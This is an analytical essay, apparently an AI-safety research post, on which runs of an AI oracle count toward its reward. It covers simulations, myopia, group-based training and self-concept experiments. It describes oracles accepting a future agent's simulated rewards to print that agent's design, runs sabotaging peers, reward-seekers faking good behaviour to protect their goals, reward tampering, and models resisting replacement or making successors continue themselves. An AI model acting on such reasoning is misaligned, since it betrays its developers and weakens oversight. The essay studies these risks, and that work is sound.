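Piccione and Rubinstein support the counting rule with long-run frequencies. If a person faces the whole problem repeatedly, the rule gives the proportion of their moments of choice that fall at each point. The sharing rule can lead a person to accept a losing bet. In their example, a path with one moment of choice and a path with two are equally likely. A person who uses the sharing rule has a credence of 1/2 in the short path, so they accept a bet that pays $1.10 on the short path and costs $1 on the long one. If somebody offers the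 bet at every moment of choice, the person wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is right.

Sleeping Beauty's situation has the same structure. Her credence in tails is 2/3 under the counting rule and 1/2 under the sharing rule. Armstrong's coupon prices are likewise 2/3 for a Beauty who adds up her gains and 1/2 for one who averages them.

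### Planning ahead and choosing in the moment

An oracle whose credence depends on its own answers is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example. A man in a bar plans his drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

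If he has to do the same thing at every intersection, he should plan to keep driving, since a plan to exit would always make him leave at the first one. Once he is on the road, however, he is equally likely under that plan to be at either intersection, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences are the same. If he then reasons that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he must be at the first one now and should drive on, which was his original plan.

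Tossing a coin at each intersection helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If he keeps driving with probability *s* each time, his expected payoff is

$$4s(1-s) + s^2 = 4s - 3s^2$$

This is highest at *s* = 2/3, when it equals 4/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3. Under the counting rule, a driver following this plan has a credence of 0.6 that he is at the first intersection. If he could now choose a new *s* for the rest of the journey, he would pick *s* = 1/3 and so exit with probability 2/3, twice as often as planned. The only plan he would not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, and it is worth only about 1.19.

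In one solution that Piccione and Rubinstein consider, the driver treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. If he expects to exit there with probability 1/3, exiting and driving on are both worth 8/5 at the present intersection, so he has no reason to depart from the best plan. This solution works with the counting rule but not with the sharing rule. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that a careful analysis finds no paradox or inconsistency.

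*Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that the driver's two decisions match only because of his poor memory, without any outside predictor. The oracle's decisions match because its runs share a program and inputs, so it can face a similar conflict between planning ahead and choosing in the moment.

Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *N* is 99, and the oracle judges a plan by the average score of the runs that would exist under it. Printing the sound design averages 0.9, while printing the paying agent's design averages 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.84. An oracle that plans ahead for all its runs therefore chooses the sound design.

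Suppose an oracle chooses in the moment and expects its other runs to print the paying agent's design. Under the sharing rule, *p* is 0.198. Printing the paying agent's design is again worth about 0.84, but printing the sound design is worth 0.9 × 0.802, or about 0.72. The oracle therefore prints the paying agent's design, although it would have scored higher on average if all its runs had printed the sound one.

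The difference comes from how the two calculations treat the simulations. If the oracle plans ahead, its calculation includes no simulations when it prints the sound design. If it chooses in the moment, it takes the simulations as given and allows for the possibility that it is in one and will get a reward of 0. With 99 simulations, the two methods can disagree whenever *q* is between about 0.09 and 0.5. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the driver's trouble to a similar source. Standard decision theory treats the state of the world as independent of what the decision-maker does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first.

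### Myopic agents that do not know their place

Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems with Myopia*, show how an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later can still act as though it did. In their main example, an agent can press a button for a reward of 1. In one variant, pressing it costs 10 to every agent at a timestep later than 1,000. An agent that knows it is at timestep 5 presses the button, because the cost falls on others. An agent that doesn't know the timestep risks paying the cost itself. If *p* is its credence that the current timestep is later than 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10*p*, so it holds back when *p* is above 10%. (The oracle's threshold is 1/11 instead of 1/10 because the sound design's advantage of 0.1 exists only in the office, while the button always pays 1.)

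Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. With probability 1/2, the game swaps the players' actions, so each receives the reward for what the other tried to do. The table gives the printed payoffs and the average payoffs with the swap.

| Actions | Printed payoffs | Average with a 50% chance of a swap |
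|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −1 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 0.5 each |
| Both defect | −1 each | −1 each |

With the swap, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so even myopic players cooperate. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose society's rules without knowing their own place in it, which gives selfish people a reason to look after everyone.

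The printed payoffs aren't quite those of a prisoner's dilemma. Against a defector, a player gets −1 whether it cooperates or defects. Defection is therefore only weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better, and one player cooperating while the other defects is also an equilibrium. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Changing the payoff for mutual defection to 0 each fixes this without affecting the conclusion. Cooperation is then better whenever the chance of a swap is above 1/3.

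Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately limited decision theory whose users "always think they know who they are". One reader objects that an agent can also be certain that it is in a simulation. An own-run oracle with that certainty has a *p* of 1 and always prints the paying agent's design. The oracle would have to be certain that it is not in a simulation, and the reader doubts that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

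They also mention that BoMAI might avoid the problem because it plans with only its most probable world-model. The same reader replies that this helps only if the oracle thinks it probably isn't in a simulation. If BoMAI had one model for the office and one for the simulations, it would ignore the simulations until *p* reached 1/2 rather than 1/11, but at *p* = 0.99 it would ignore the office.

### Is it a belief at all?

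In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) challenges the separation between value and belief. She concentrates on cases in which someone knows every fact about the world except which of several indistinguishable people they are. She argues that rationality doesn't require any particular credences in these cases, because the credences only express how much the person cares about each of the people they might be.

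In one of her examples, scientists make five copies of a person and randomly give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies spend a year in comas and receive food in proportion to their numbers, so they wake with different weights. Before learning her weight, each copy has to bet on her number. The copies are in the same mental state, so they all bet the same way. They should bet on 1, which two of them have, if they want the largest total winnings, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass. Repeating the experiment wouldn't prove either bet wrong, because the best bet depends on the goal.

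The formula for the own-run reading fits this argument, because an oracle that cared about the runs in proportion to the weights *c_i* would use the same formula. An own-run oracle that is certain it is in the office chooses the same designs as an original-run oracle. Adlam would accept "you are probably in a simulation" only with a condition, such as "if you care equally about all your copies".

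The dispute is only about how to divide credence among the runs of a single world. Her argument doesn't cover whether the firm will build the paying agent or whether the agent will run its simulations, which also affect *p*. Those are ordinary questions, and evidence about computers and budgets bears on them.

Belief and preference also respond differently to new information. Suppose the paying agent mistakenly writes the date in some of its simulations in a format the firm never uses. An own-run oracle that notices the mistake raises its *p* and has more reason to print the paying agent's design, while an oracle that cares only about the office run gains nothing by changing its answer. People could use such mistakes to tell the two oracles apart, but a run with the wrong date format no longer matches Monday's episode.

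## Which reading would training produce?

Unlike BoMAI, whose objective is part of its algorithm, a language model gets whatever aims it has from training. Developers score its answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. An oracle trained this way could end up with any of the five readings, or with nothing that should be called an objective, and developers may not be able to tell which from its scores.

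### Which runs affect the training?

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode starts when the model acts and covers the period that training actively punishes the model for not optimising. It includes only events that can affect the updates to the model's weights. If training lasts from January to the end of June, no update can depend on later events, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long and can be much shorter.

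Suppose the haulage firm's developers train the oracle only on the scores the engineer enters on the day. Monday's run in the office is then inside the incentivised episode. The safety team's replay in June and the paying agent's simulations years later are outside it, because nobody trains on their results. Training neither rewards nor punishes the oracle for caring about those later runs.

The two kinds of episode can also differ without any copies. If the developers wait for the score the firm enters after six months of warehouse trials, the incentivised episode for Monday's answer lasts six months, although everyone at the firm would still say the episode took a few minutes. By the time the firm enters the score, an agent built from the design might be able to influence it.

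Training penalizes the oracle for acting on a concern for simulated runs if this lowers its score. Suppose an oracle with the total reading thinks there is a 1% chance that the paying agent will run 99 simulations. It prints the paying agent's design and gets 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the update makes that answer less likely. But if the oracle knows that the firm throws away every design printed in training, it has nothing to gain from printing the paying agent's design. It prints the sound design and gets 0.9, the same score as an oracle that cares only about the original run.

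In a comment on Carlsmith's report, a reader calls the idea of an incentivised episode confused. The reader objects to the claim that, by definition, training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond that episode. Knowing which events cause the updates doesn't tell us which goals the updates favour. For example, developers could inspect a model's internal workings and reward patterns that indicate concern for the distant future. Each update would depend only on present events, yet would push the model towards a long-term goal. The reader doesn't think it matters that such pressure is indirect, since keeping *x* small also keeps *x*² small.

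Carlsmith considers a similar case in which a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. He still counts the profit goal as beyond-episode, because the updates depend on someone's present judgement rather than on the profit itself. He also accepts that a model trained to collect gold coins during a ten-minute episode might learn the goal of maximizing coins over all time, if that goal is simpler and earns the same reward.

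The reader seems right about the words "by definition", which matters for the oracle. If no simulated run affects an update, then no simulated reward shaped the oracle's aims. Its goal might still include simulated rewards, if that happened to be the simplest goal that fit its training. It's hard to say which reading is simplest. The own-run reading is simpler to state in English, because it needs no idea of an original and no way of adding up copies, but that may have little to do with how simple it is in a network's weights.

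### Short-sighted agents that cooperate

Carlsmith illustrates how designers can misjudge an episode with an imagined agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent that maximises its episode's reward takes the 1. An agent that always gave would receive 10 a day from the second day on.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a test like this with smaller payoffs. In their test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step.

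| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Permanent cooperation therefore gives an average reward of 0, and permanent defection gives −½. The learning algorithms ignored all future reward, so an agent as short-sighted as intended would defect. An agent failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

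Agents trained with REINFORCE passed the test. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. While the policy stays the same, the agent's previous move doesn't affect its current one. A good starting position is therefore equally likely before either move, and defecting gets ½ more reward on average. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory, although he is unsure of the details. An agent that starts in a good position gets more reward than it expected, and he wonders whether this could reinforce the habits that put it there.

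Q-learning sometimes failed. This method keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. An agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the time before, and −½ when it defects, because it also defected the time before. The average for cooperation can then be as high as the average for defection, even though cooperating lowers the reward by ½ whatever the previous move was.

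In the experiment, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time, with both averages at about −0.07. The other 20 learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues had set the agent's previous move to cooperation and given it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect, so there were no failures.

The most frequent failures came from population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though REINFORCE was still training each one to be short-sighted.

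For example, suppose five agents all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defection and gets ½, so the procedure replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy gets ½, but the first defector now acts after its own defection and drops to −½, below the cooperators. Defection doesn't spread easily because each new defector gets ½ only once.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its normal low level, although with ten agents and the shortest interval it still reached 20% at times. Moving the agents stopped the Q-learning failures completely, but it did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

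These results date from 2020, and each policy-gradient agent had only one adjustable number, so we can't use them to estimate how often a large language model would fail. But they show that the written objective doesn't determine which consequences a system learns to pursue. Suppose the developers train 100 versions of the oracle, add up each version's scores over all its runs, and keep the version with the highest total. An answer that slightly lowered the score of one run but raised the total score of that version's other runs by more could survive this selection, even if every individual update made that answer less likely.

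Carlsmith mentions a looser form of selection, in which researchers try various training methods and keep the ones that work, but he expects it to be weak compared with the training updates. Neither the updates nor this looser selection can favour an oracle for the rewards it gets in the simulating agent's simulations, because the simulations happen after selection is over.

### Four answers to one prompt

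Parallel runs of one episode are a normal part of language model training. In group-based reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times and a grader scores each answer. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and some versions also divide by the spread of the scores. Training then makes answers that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. All the runs in a group receive the same inputs, so they are matching runs.

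The table shows three invented groups of four runs. In the first, the runs can't affect one another. In the other two, they share a test server, and each run would score 0.6 if it left the others alone.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated: three print the sound design, one the paying agent's | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.875 | +0.025 for each sound design, −0.075 for the other |
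| Shared server: one run spends effort on helping the rest | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.65 | −0.15 for the helper, +0.05 for the rest |
| Shared server: one run sabotages the rest | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.375 | +0.225 for the saboteur, −0.075 for the rest |

In the isolated group, training makes the sound design more probable. If the fourth run had printed that design, its own reward and the total would each have risen by 0.1 and the average by 0.025. Isolated runs are the case in which all the readings lead to the same choice, the sound design, so neither the developers nor the training procedure could distinguish which reading the oracle has, even with a million such groups.

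The readings do lead to different behaviour in the helper's group. An oracle that counts the total or the average would help, because helping raises the total from 2.4 to 2.6 and the average from 0.6 to 0.65. Training makes helping less probable, because the helper's own score is below the mean. This is true even if helping has become common. If all four runs help, each gets 0.8. If one of them stops, it gets 0.9 and the others drop to 0.7, so the update favours the run that stopped.

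Training doesn't favor the update reading here either. All four rewards go into training, so an AI following this reading would count all four and help. But the updates best fit the narrower goal of a high reward for the run that produced this answer, which in practice is the own-run reading.

The pressure can go too far, as the saboteur's group shows. The saboteur's own score does not rise, but the others' losses lower the mean that is subtracted from it, so the saboteur still gains. Redwood Research raised this risk about group-based training, and added that methods that compare an answer with answers to merely similar prompts might also favour sabotage. Both shared-server groups depend on runs being able to reach each other, which a careful developer would normally prevent.

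An oracle with the own-run reading could still go wrong in training if it suspects that it is in a simulation. If its credence in that is above 1/11, it prints the paying agent's design, and in a real training run the engineer's 0.8 then counts against that answer. Redwood Research argues more generally that an AI will score higher if it always acts as though it is in training than if it tries less hard when it wrongly thinks it is elsewhere. But training may favor this behavior only weakly if the AI will be more confident in ordinary use that it is outside training than it ever was during training.

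If a request appeared in training, this pressure also affects the oracle's answer in every simulation of the same episode, because the oracle follows the same policy in all matching runs. Monday's request is probably new. If so, the oracle's answer depends on how it generalises from other requests, which the training scores don't determine.

### What the scores are evidence of

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations can never separate a message from what the message refers to. Suppose we send the agent a large reward because we like some feature of the world, and it has to work out which feature. It could decide that we liked sending rewards, and no observation could rule that out. The agent would then have an incentive to take control of how its reward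 reaches it.

The argument extends to the readings. Let *D* be all the rewards the oracle has received, *T* the hypothesis that its goal is the total over matching runs, and *O* the hypothesis that its goal is the reward of the original run. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(O \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid O)} \cdot \frac{P(T)}{P(O)}$$

If every training run was isolated, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the oracle ends training with the odds it started with. An oracle that gives *T* a probability of 1% at the start still gives it 1% after a million episodes.

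If the oracle weighs its two possible goals by their probabilities, and a unit of reward counts the same under both, then in the example with 99 certain simulations any weight above about 0.1% on the total reading favours the paying agent's design, so one per cent is enough. BoMAI would escape this particular problem if *O* were more probable, because it plans with only its most probable world-model.

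Rubi and Johannes reach a similar conclusion about oracles that learn to make predictions from historical data. An oracle could try to make each individual prediction as accurate as possible, to maximise its total accuracy over every prediction it will ever make, or to minimise its total inaccuracy. All three goals lead to equally good performance in training. In use, an oracle maximising total accuracy would want many easy questions in quick succession, while one minimising total inaccuracy would prefer not to be asked any. As with the total reading, changing how one counts reverses the value of an extra run.

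Rubi and Johannes find the same problem with an oracle's way of reasoning. A clever oracle that took account of the link between its choices and its copies' choices would act the same as a causal oracle in training, and would act differently only where doing so benefited it. They think it is at least plausible that training produces an oracle that considers each prediction separately, but they know of no method that could guarantee or check this.

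All of this assumes that the trained system pursues reward, which critics doubt. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether such systems really optimise reward and whether models "get reward" at all. In policy-gradient training, reward is a number that the software uses to adjust the weights, and the network that writes the design may never receive it as an input. The doubt hardly applies to BoMAI, which explicitly searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward. It applies more to a language model, in which training may only have strengthened habits, such as checking a design for faults.

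An oracle made up of such habits has none of the five readings. It would print a sound design both in the office and in a simulation because that is how it answers requests for designs, and an offer of 99 simulated rewards would not change that. Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect something like this from predictors. For a predictor, reporting its estimates honestly is simpler than working out which report would score best, and it scores just as well in training.

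de Font Reaulx takes another line in slides from 2026, arguing that reward signals inform an agent about value and do not constitute it. If an oracle treated its rewards this way, the engineer's 0.9 would be evidence that the design is good. Rerunning the episode to produce more scores would be as pointless as photocopying an exam certificate in the hope of knowing more physics. But an agent that has to learn what its rewards are evidence of still faces the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe.

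### One set of estimates

The essay that regards beyond-episode reward-seekers as essentially schemers also estimates how likely they are. Its author considers near-future models that seek reward for its own sake and gives tentative credences for three types:

| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Seeks reward only on the current episode | 55% |
| Seeks reward beyond the episode, and behaves well in training to protect that goal from change | 25% |
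| Seeks reward beyond the episode, without protecting the goal | 20% |

These figures are one author's judgement, and no experiment supports them. They also don't estimate how likely a model is to seek reward at all.

Training before reinforcement learning could favor a wider goal. The texts a model first learns from usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its runs were one individual, and developers then train it to have a consistent character. If the model then starts to seek reward while thinking of itself this way, it may want reward for every run of its weights. There is some weak evidence for this. Researchers asked a model they had deliberately trained to cheat for reward to write a prompt for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, although nobody would use the detector on that episode.

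The main counterargument is that training penalises a wider goal once episodes interact. Suppose developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on a task. A model that wants reward in later episodes might hide its cheating so that the developers don't block the method, and would then score badly on the confession. The helper in the group of four loses out in the same way. The author thinks current training mostly lacks such interactions but expects more of them as developers train models to work together on shared code.

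A model could avoid this pressure by giving up some reward now so that training doesn't change its goal. The author doubts that near-future models will be good at this. A small change may also be enough to turn one kind of reward-seeker into the other, because both want the same thing and differ only in what they count as themselves. That helps training narrow the goal, but the goal might widen again once the model is in use, for example through notes that one run leaves for the next.

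The author's 45% estimate covers the two beyond-episode types, not the total reading, which counts only matching runs. But an AI that wants reward for all runs of its weights would count the paying agent's simulations among them, so the difference may not matter for the oracle's choice of design.

### What do language models count as themselves?

Several recent experiments test whether a model has a stable idea of itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) starts from models' lack of stable self-identification and describes telling them which model they were, either truthfully or by naming a rival. Telling them the truth strongly affected how much they preferred their own name. If a line in the prompt can do this, a model's idea of itself is probably easy to change.

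Other experiments test whether models recognise their own writing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a model that can distinguish its own text from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, given only a sentence or two. The paper then examines which texts the model claims as its own when it plays various characters.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next word. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had lower entropy when reading text it had written as the character it was currently playing. Entropy was lowest when that character was the default assistant. An oracle can't use this kind of recognition to work out which run it is in, because matching runs share the same weights, character and inputs.

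The closest experiment to the question of copies is by Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained separate versions of five open-weight models, each to hold one of five ideas of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training data for each idea was 1,200 short questions and answers about identity, filtered to remove statements of preference, intention or value judgement. They then gave the models hypothetical situations with a fixed list of choices and, in most cases, sampled 64 answers per situation from each version.

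In one situation, a second deployment has the same weights, context, goal and preferences. In another, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one. In a third, the maintainer proposes to make a copy with no practical use. The table gives average percentages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself |
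|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Without identity training, the models almost never called an exact copy "me". This counts somewhat against the worry that language models start out thinking of all their runs as one individual, and fits the own-run reading better than the total reading. But training on just 1,200 short questions and answers changed both what the models called themselves and what they approved of. The 39% for the family versions probably understates the effect, because many of their negative answers described the two deployments as parts of one self.

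Hao and Ho's definition of an instance explicitly excludes a replay of the same context, so it is the closest of the five definitions to the own-run reading. Their weights definition covers every run of the same weights, whatever the inputs. Unlike the total and average readings, none of the five definitions covers only matching runs.

They also asked the models to configure a more capable successor, a task similar to the oracle's. Models without identity training chose a successor that follows its human operator in 96% of answers. The family, goal and preference versions did so in only 41% to 46%, and in 43% to 48% they trained the successor as a continuation of themselves. The weights and instance versions stayed near 96%, at 85% and 86%. A successor has new weights and runs as a new process, so neither version could survive in it.

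All of these are choices that models stated in imagined situations. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and no model could act on its answer. The situations also contain no rewards. A model can call a copy "me" and still care only about the engineer's score, just as Sleeping Beauty can know that Tuesday's awakening is her own and still leave its winnings out of her calculations. To find out which reading a model has, researchers would have to let one run give up some of its score to raise another's, as the helper does on the shared server.

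## Can a designer fix which runs count?

Training scores fit several of the readings equally well, so designers who want the oracle to count only the office run have to fix that in some other way. Armstrong proposes giving the oracle an instruction such as "you are the Oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question", and adding that if this is false, it should behave as if it were true.

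The instruction serves anti-FDT, a decision rule that Armstrong designed to stop oracles from making deals with each other. The name refers to functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a choice as deciding what every copy of the chooser does. The designers first pick a default output, such as a blank page. The oracle supposes that it and all its copies and simulations will print the default, and works out how everyone else would respond. It then holds those responses and the copies' outputs fixed and chooses its own answer based on what that answer will cause. If the second of the two counterfactual oracles expects a blank page from the first, it gains nothing by hiding an agent's design in its forecast, so it prints an honest forecast. The first oracle's best answer is then an honest forecast too.

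The rule fails if the oracle doesn't know which run it is in, because it may then coordinate with its copies. Armstrong therefore wants the designers to specify its position before it considers any policy or action.

The rule limits how an oracle reasons about its copies, but it doesn't stop the oracle from counting their rewards. Suppose the default is the sound design, and the parts supplier's system simulated Monday's episode on Friday, rewarding only the runs that printed the paying agent's design. An oracle that follows the rule assumes that Friday's runs printed the sound design and that it is in the office now, so it prints the sound design. Suppose instead that the oracle has the total reading, and the paying agent will reward all of its 99 simulated runs whatever they print. By ordinary cause and effect, printing the agent's design is then worth 99.8 and printing the sound design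 0.9.

The first half of the instruction, "You are the oracle in this box", is a claim about where the oracle is. If an own-run oracle believes it, its credence that it is in a simulation drops to 0 and it prints the sound design. The second half, "Behave as if you were", asks an oracle in a simulation to work for the engineer's score, which amounts to the original-run reading. An own-run oracle that suspects it is in a simulation has no reason to comply, because it would score 0 in the simulation by complying and 1 by refusing. The second half works only if the designers have already built it into what the oracle maximises or how it decides.

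### What is special about this box?

A commenter under Armstrong's post asked how anyone could specify the oracle's position at all. If the oracle is a supervised learning model, a network trained on examples with known answers, then a distant superintelligence simulating its surroundings could have generated its current input and all of its training data. It is unclear what makes the box the designers have in mind the one that counts, rather than a box in such a simulation. Redwood Research mentions a related case from Carlsmith, which it calls speculative. In that case, an AI with short-term goals believes that a future AI has taken over and is simulating it to encourage it to help with the takeover.

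The reply was to describe two kinds of world to the oracle, one in which it is part of a galaxy of stars that obeys the laws of physics, and one in which it is a simulation inside another AI that produces the same observations. The designers would ask the oracle to give the second kind a prior probability of zero. According to the reply, this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but would work against most.

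The commenter answered that this assumes the designers can set the prior before they build the oracle, or at least design a training process that produces it. If they scale up ordinary training until the model answers questions well, they can't add the prior afterwards through an instruction in the question, because the superintelligence can include the same instruction in its simulations. In those simulations, the best-scoring answer may be whatever the superintelligence wants the model to print, regardless of the instruction.

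The commenter seems right about instructions, but the proposed prior has further problems. The paying agent belongs to the ordinary galaxy. The firm builds it, and it runs its simulations in the same world as the office run, so a prior that rules out worlds inside other AIs doesn't exclude those simulations. To exclude them, the oracle would have to give zero probability to being in one of them, which is a belief about its place in the world. It could instead rule out every world in which anyone simulates the episode. It would then expect the paying agent never to pay, and would print the sound design under all five readings, but it would hold a false belief about a machine it was designing.

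The other difficulty is that a very small probability of simulation may not be enough, because a large enough number of simulations can offset any probability above zero. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone runs a billion simulations of the episode. If it weights worlds by their number of runs, as the counting rule requires, its credence that it is in a simulation is 1/2.

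Developers now have a stronger tool than an instruction in the prompt. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes it as the state of the art for instilling beliefs, such as the belief that nobody monitors the model's actions in a certain setting, though it allows that much better techniques may exist. A belief stored in the weights works well here because an agent that rewards the model in simulation needs those weights to make the simulation match, and so copies the belief too. A simulated oracle that was sure it was in the office would therefore print the sound design.

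However, the belief would have to be very specific. According to a reader of *Open Problems with Myopia*, the AI must think that it is on an original planet, where life arose naturally, and that no intelligence other than the usual parents and governments arranged the humans who built it. Behavioural tests might show that a model leans towards this belief, but they couldn't show that it gives the alternative a probability of exactly zero.

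The firm's own tests would also give the oracle reason to doubt what it is told. When the safety team replays Monday's request in June, the statement "you are in the office on Monday" is false. Redwood Research has a similar problem, that a model may not believe the offer made in what it calls honest tests. In these tests, developers truthfully offer the model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, to see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. Developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the model to be more trusting, but Redwood Research warns that both may fail, and that using the test results to train the model might just teach it to disbelieve such offers.

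### Naming the machine

Designers could instead leave the oracle's beliefs unchanged and specify the run in its objective. The oracle would maximise, say, the score stored in register 7 of the machine with serial number HF-204 by 6 p.m. on Monday. This goal is about the world and doesn't use the word "this". Meinke suggests that the text a model first learns from may favour goals that refer to something in the real world, which would help this approach.

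In this description, the serial number excludes runs on other machines, and the deadline excludes the paying agent's simulations, because the firm can't build the agent by Monday evening. Even if the objective covered all machines and added up their scores, the deadline alone would make the stake −0.1 whatever the agent promised. But the deadline wouldn't exclude the supplier's simulations on Friday. Naming a register also allows tampering, because anyone who overwrites it before 6 p.m. changes the score.

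BoMAI's definitions set their own deadline, because Cohen and colleagues require the rewarded feature to have a value between one action and the next. So events after the door opens could still settle the value that follows the last action of Monday's episode, but only until the first action of the next episode. An agent that the firm builds some weeks later would be too late to affect that value if another episode started on Tuesday, but would have time if the firm left the machine idle for a year.

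It is less clear what the description means to an oracle inside a simulation. The paying agent can copy the serial number and set the simulated clock to Monday afternoon. If the oracle takes "HF-204" to mean the real machine, its objective depends on a score that was fixed years ago, so it prints the sound design as long as it gives some probability to being in the office. If it takes "HF-204" to mean whatever machine it appears to be running on, its objective depends on the number in the simulated register, which gives it a reason to print the paying agent's design. The deadline is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the real calendar or to the clock the oracle sees.

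What the serial number refers to may depend on where the oracle learned it. Someone who wakes up in a perfect replica of their house and gives their address still means the real house. Similarly, the paying agent copied weights that the developers trained on real-world data, so if the oracle learned the serial number in training, the number plausibly still refers to the machine in the office. The case of the commenter's superintelligence is harder, because if the superintelligence also generated all the training data, the oracle has never had any connection with a real HF-204.

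This tells us what the words mean, but the oracle's behaviour depends on what its network learned to pursue. In training, the machine the oracle seemed to be running on was always the real one, so both interpretations would have earned the same scores. Such a goal can also shift easily. By OpenAI's definition, a reward-seeking model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model in training, a grading program in a test or a monitor in deployment. In the agent's simulations, a model that wants to satisfy whatever is grading it would try to satisfy the agent, which gives the rewards there.

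A more abstract description, such as "a run on real hardware, outside any simulation", doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that wants to reward the oracle can load the oracle's weights onto an ordinary computer, feed in Monday's log and enter a score, all without simulating an office. That run would fit the description as well as the first one does.

Designers could also pick out the run by its effects, as the one whose reward updates the weights (the update reading). But the paying agent can carry out updates too, so the designers would have to name the developers' copy of the weights, which again raises the question of what that name means in a simulation. An oracle might also be able to influence whether its run counts. One online critic imagines an agent whose developers credibly promise to train on its data only if it misbehaves badly. Suppose a sound answer gets a reward of 0.9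 and isn't used for training, while a bad answer gets 0.3 and is. Under the update reading, the sound answer scores 0 and the bad one scores 0.3, so an oracle with this reading would misbehave to make its run count.

The reply to the critic was that training would correct this because the bad answer gets a low reward, which is plausible as long as training continues. The designers could also remove the incentive by having the oracle maximise the reward its run would receive if they trained on it. That reward is 0.9 for the sound answer and 0.3 for the bad one. But the designers would then have to specify which run counts as "its run".

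### Planning on the most probable world

BoMAI plans each episode with only its most probable world-model. Matching runs have the same history, so the office run and every simulation of it use the same model. If that model is of the office, even the simulated copies plan for the engineer's score, as the designers want.

Cohen posted an earlier draft of the BoMAI paper online as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and a commenter there raised almost exactly the question of which runs count. The commenter asked whether an AI that receives a low reward early in episode 117 has an incentive to make episode 117 happen many more times, mostly with higher rewards. Cohen replied that in any world-model, episode 117 is just one stretch of actions, observations and rewards on a tape, and that the episode doesn't happen twice in any world-model, whatever BoMAI does.

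The reply was that the worry remains even if the agent cares only about episode 117 in its "current execution". The agent might write an answer that leads people to run the episode again, with a high reward each time. It would want those other executions only because they would make it more likely that its own execution was one of the well-rewarded ones. This argument combines the own-run reading with uncertainty about which run is one's own.

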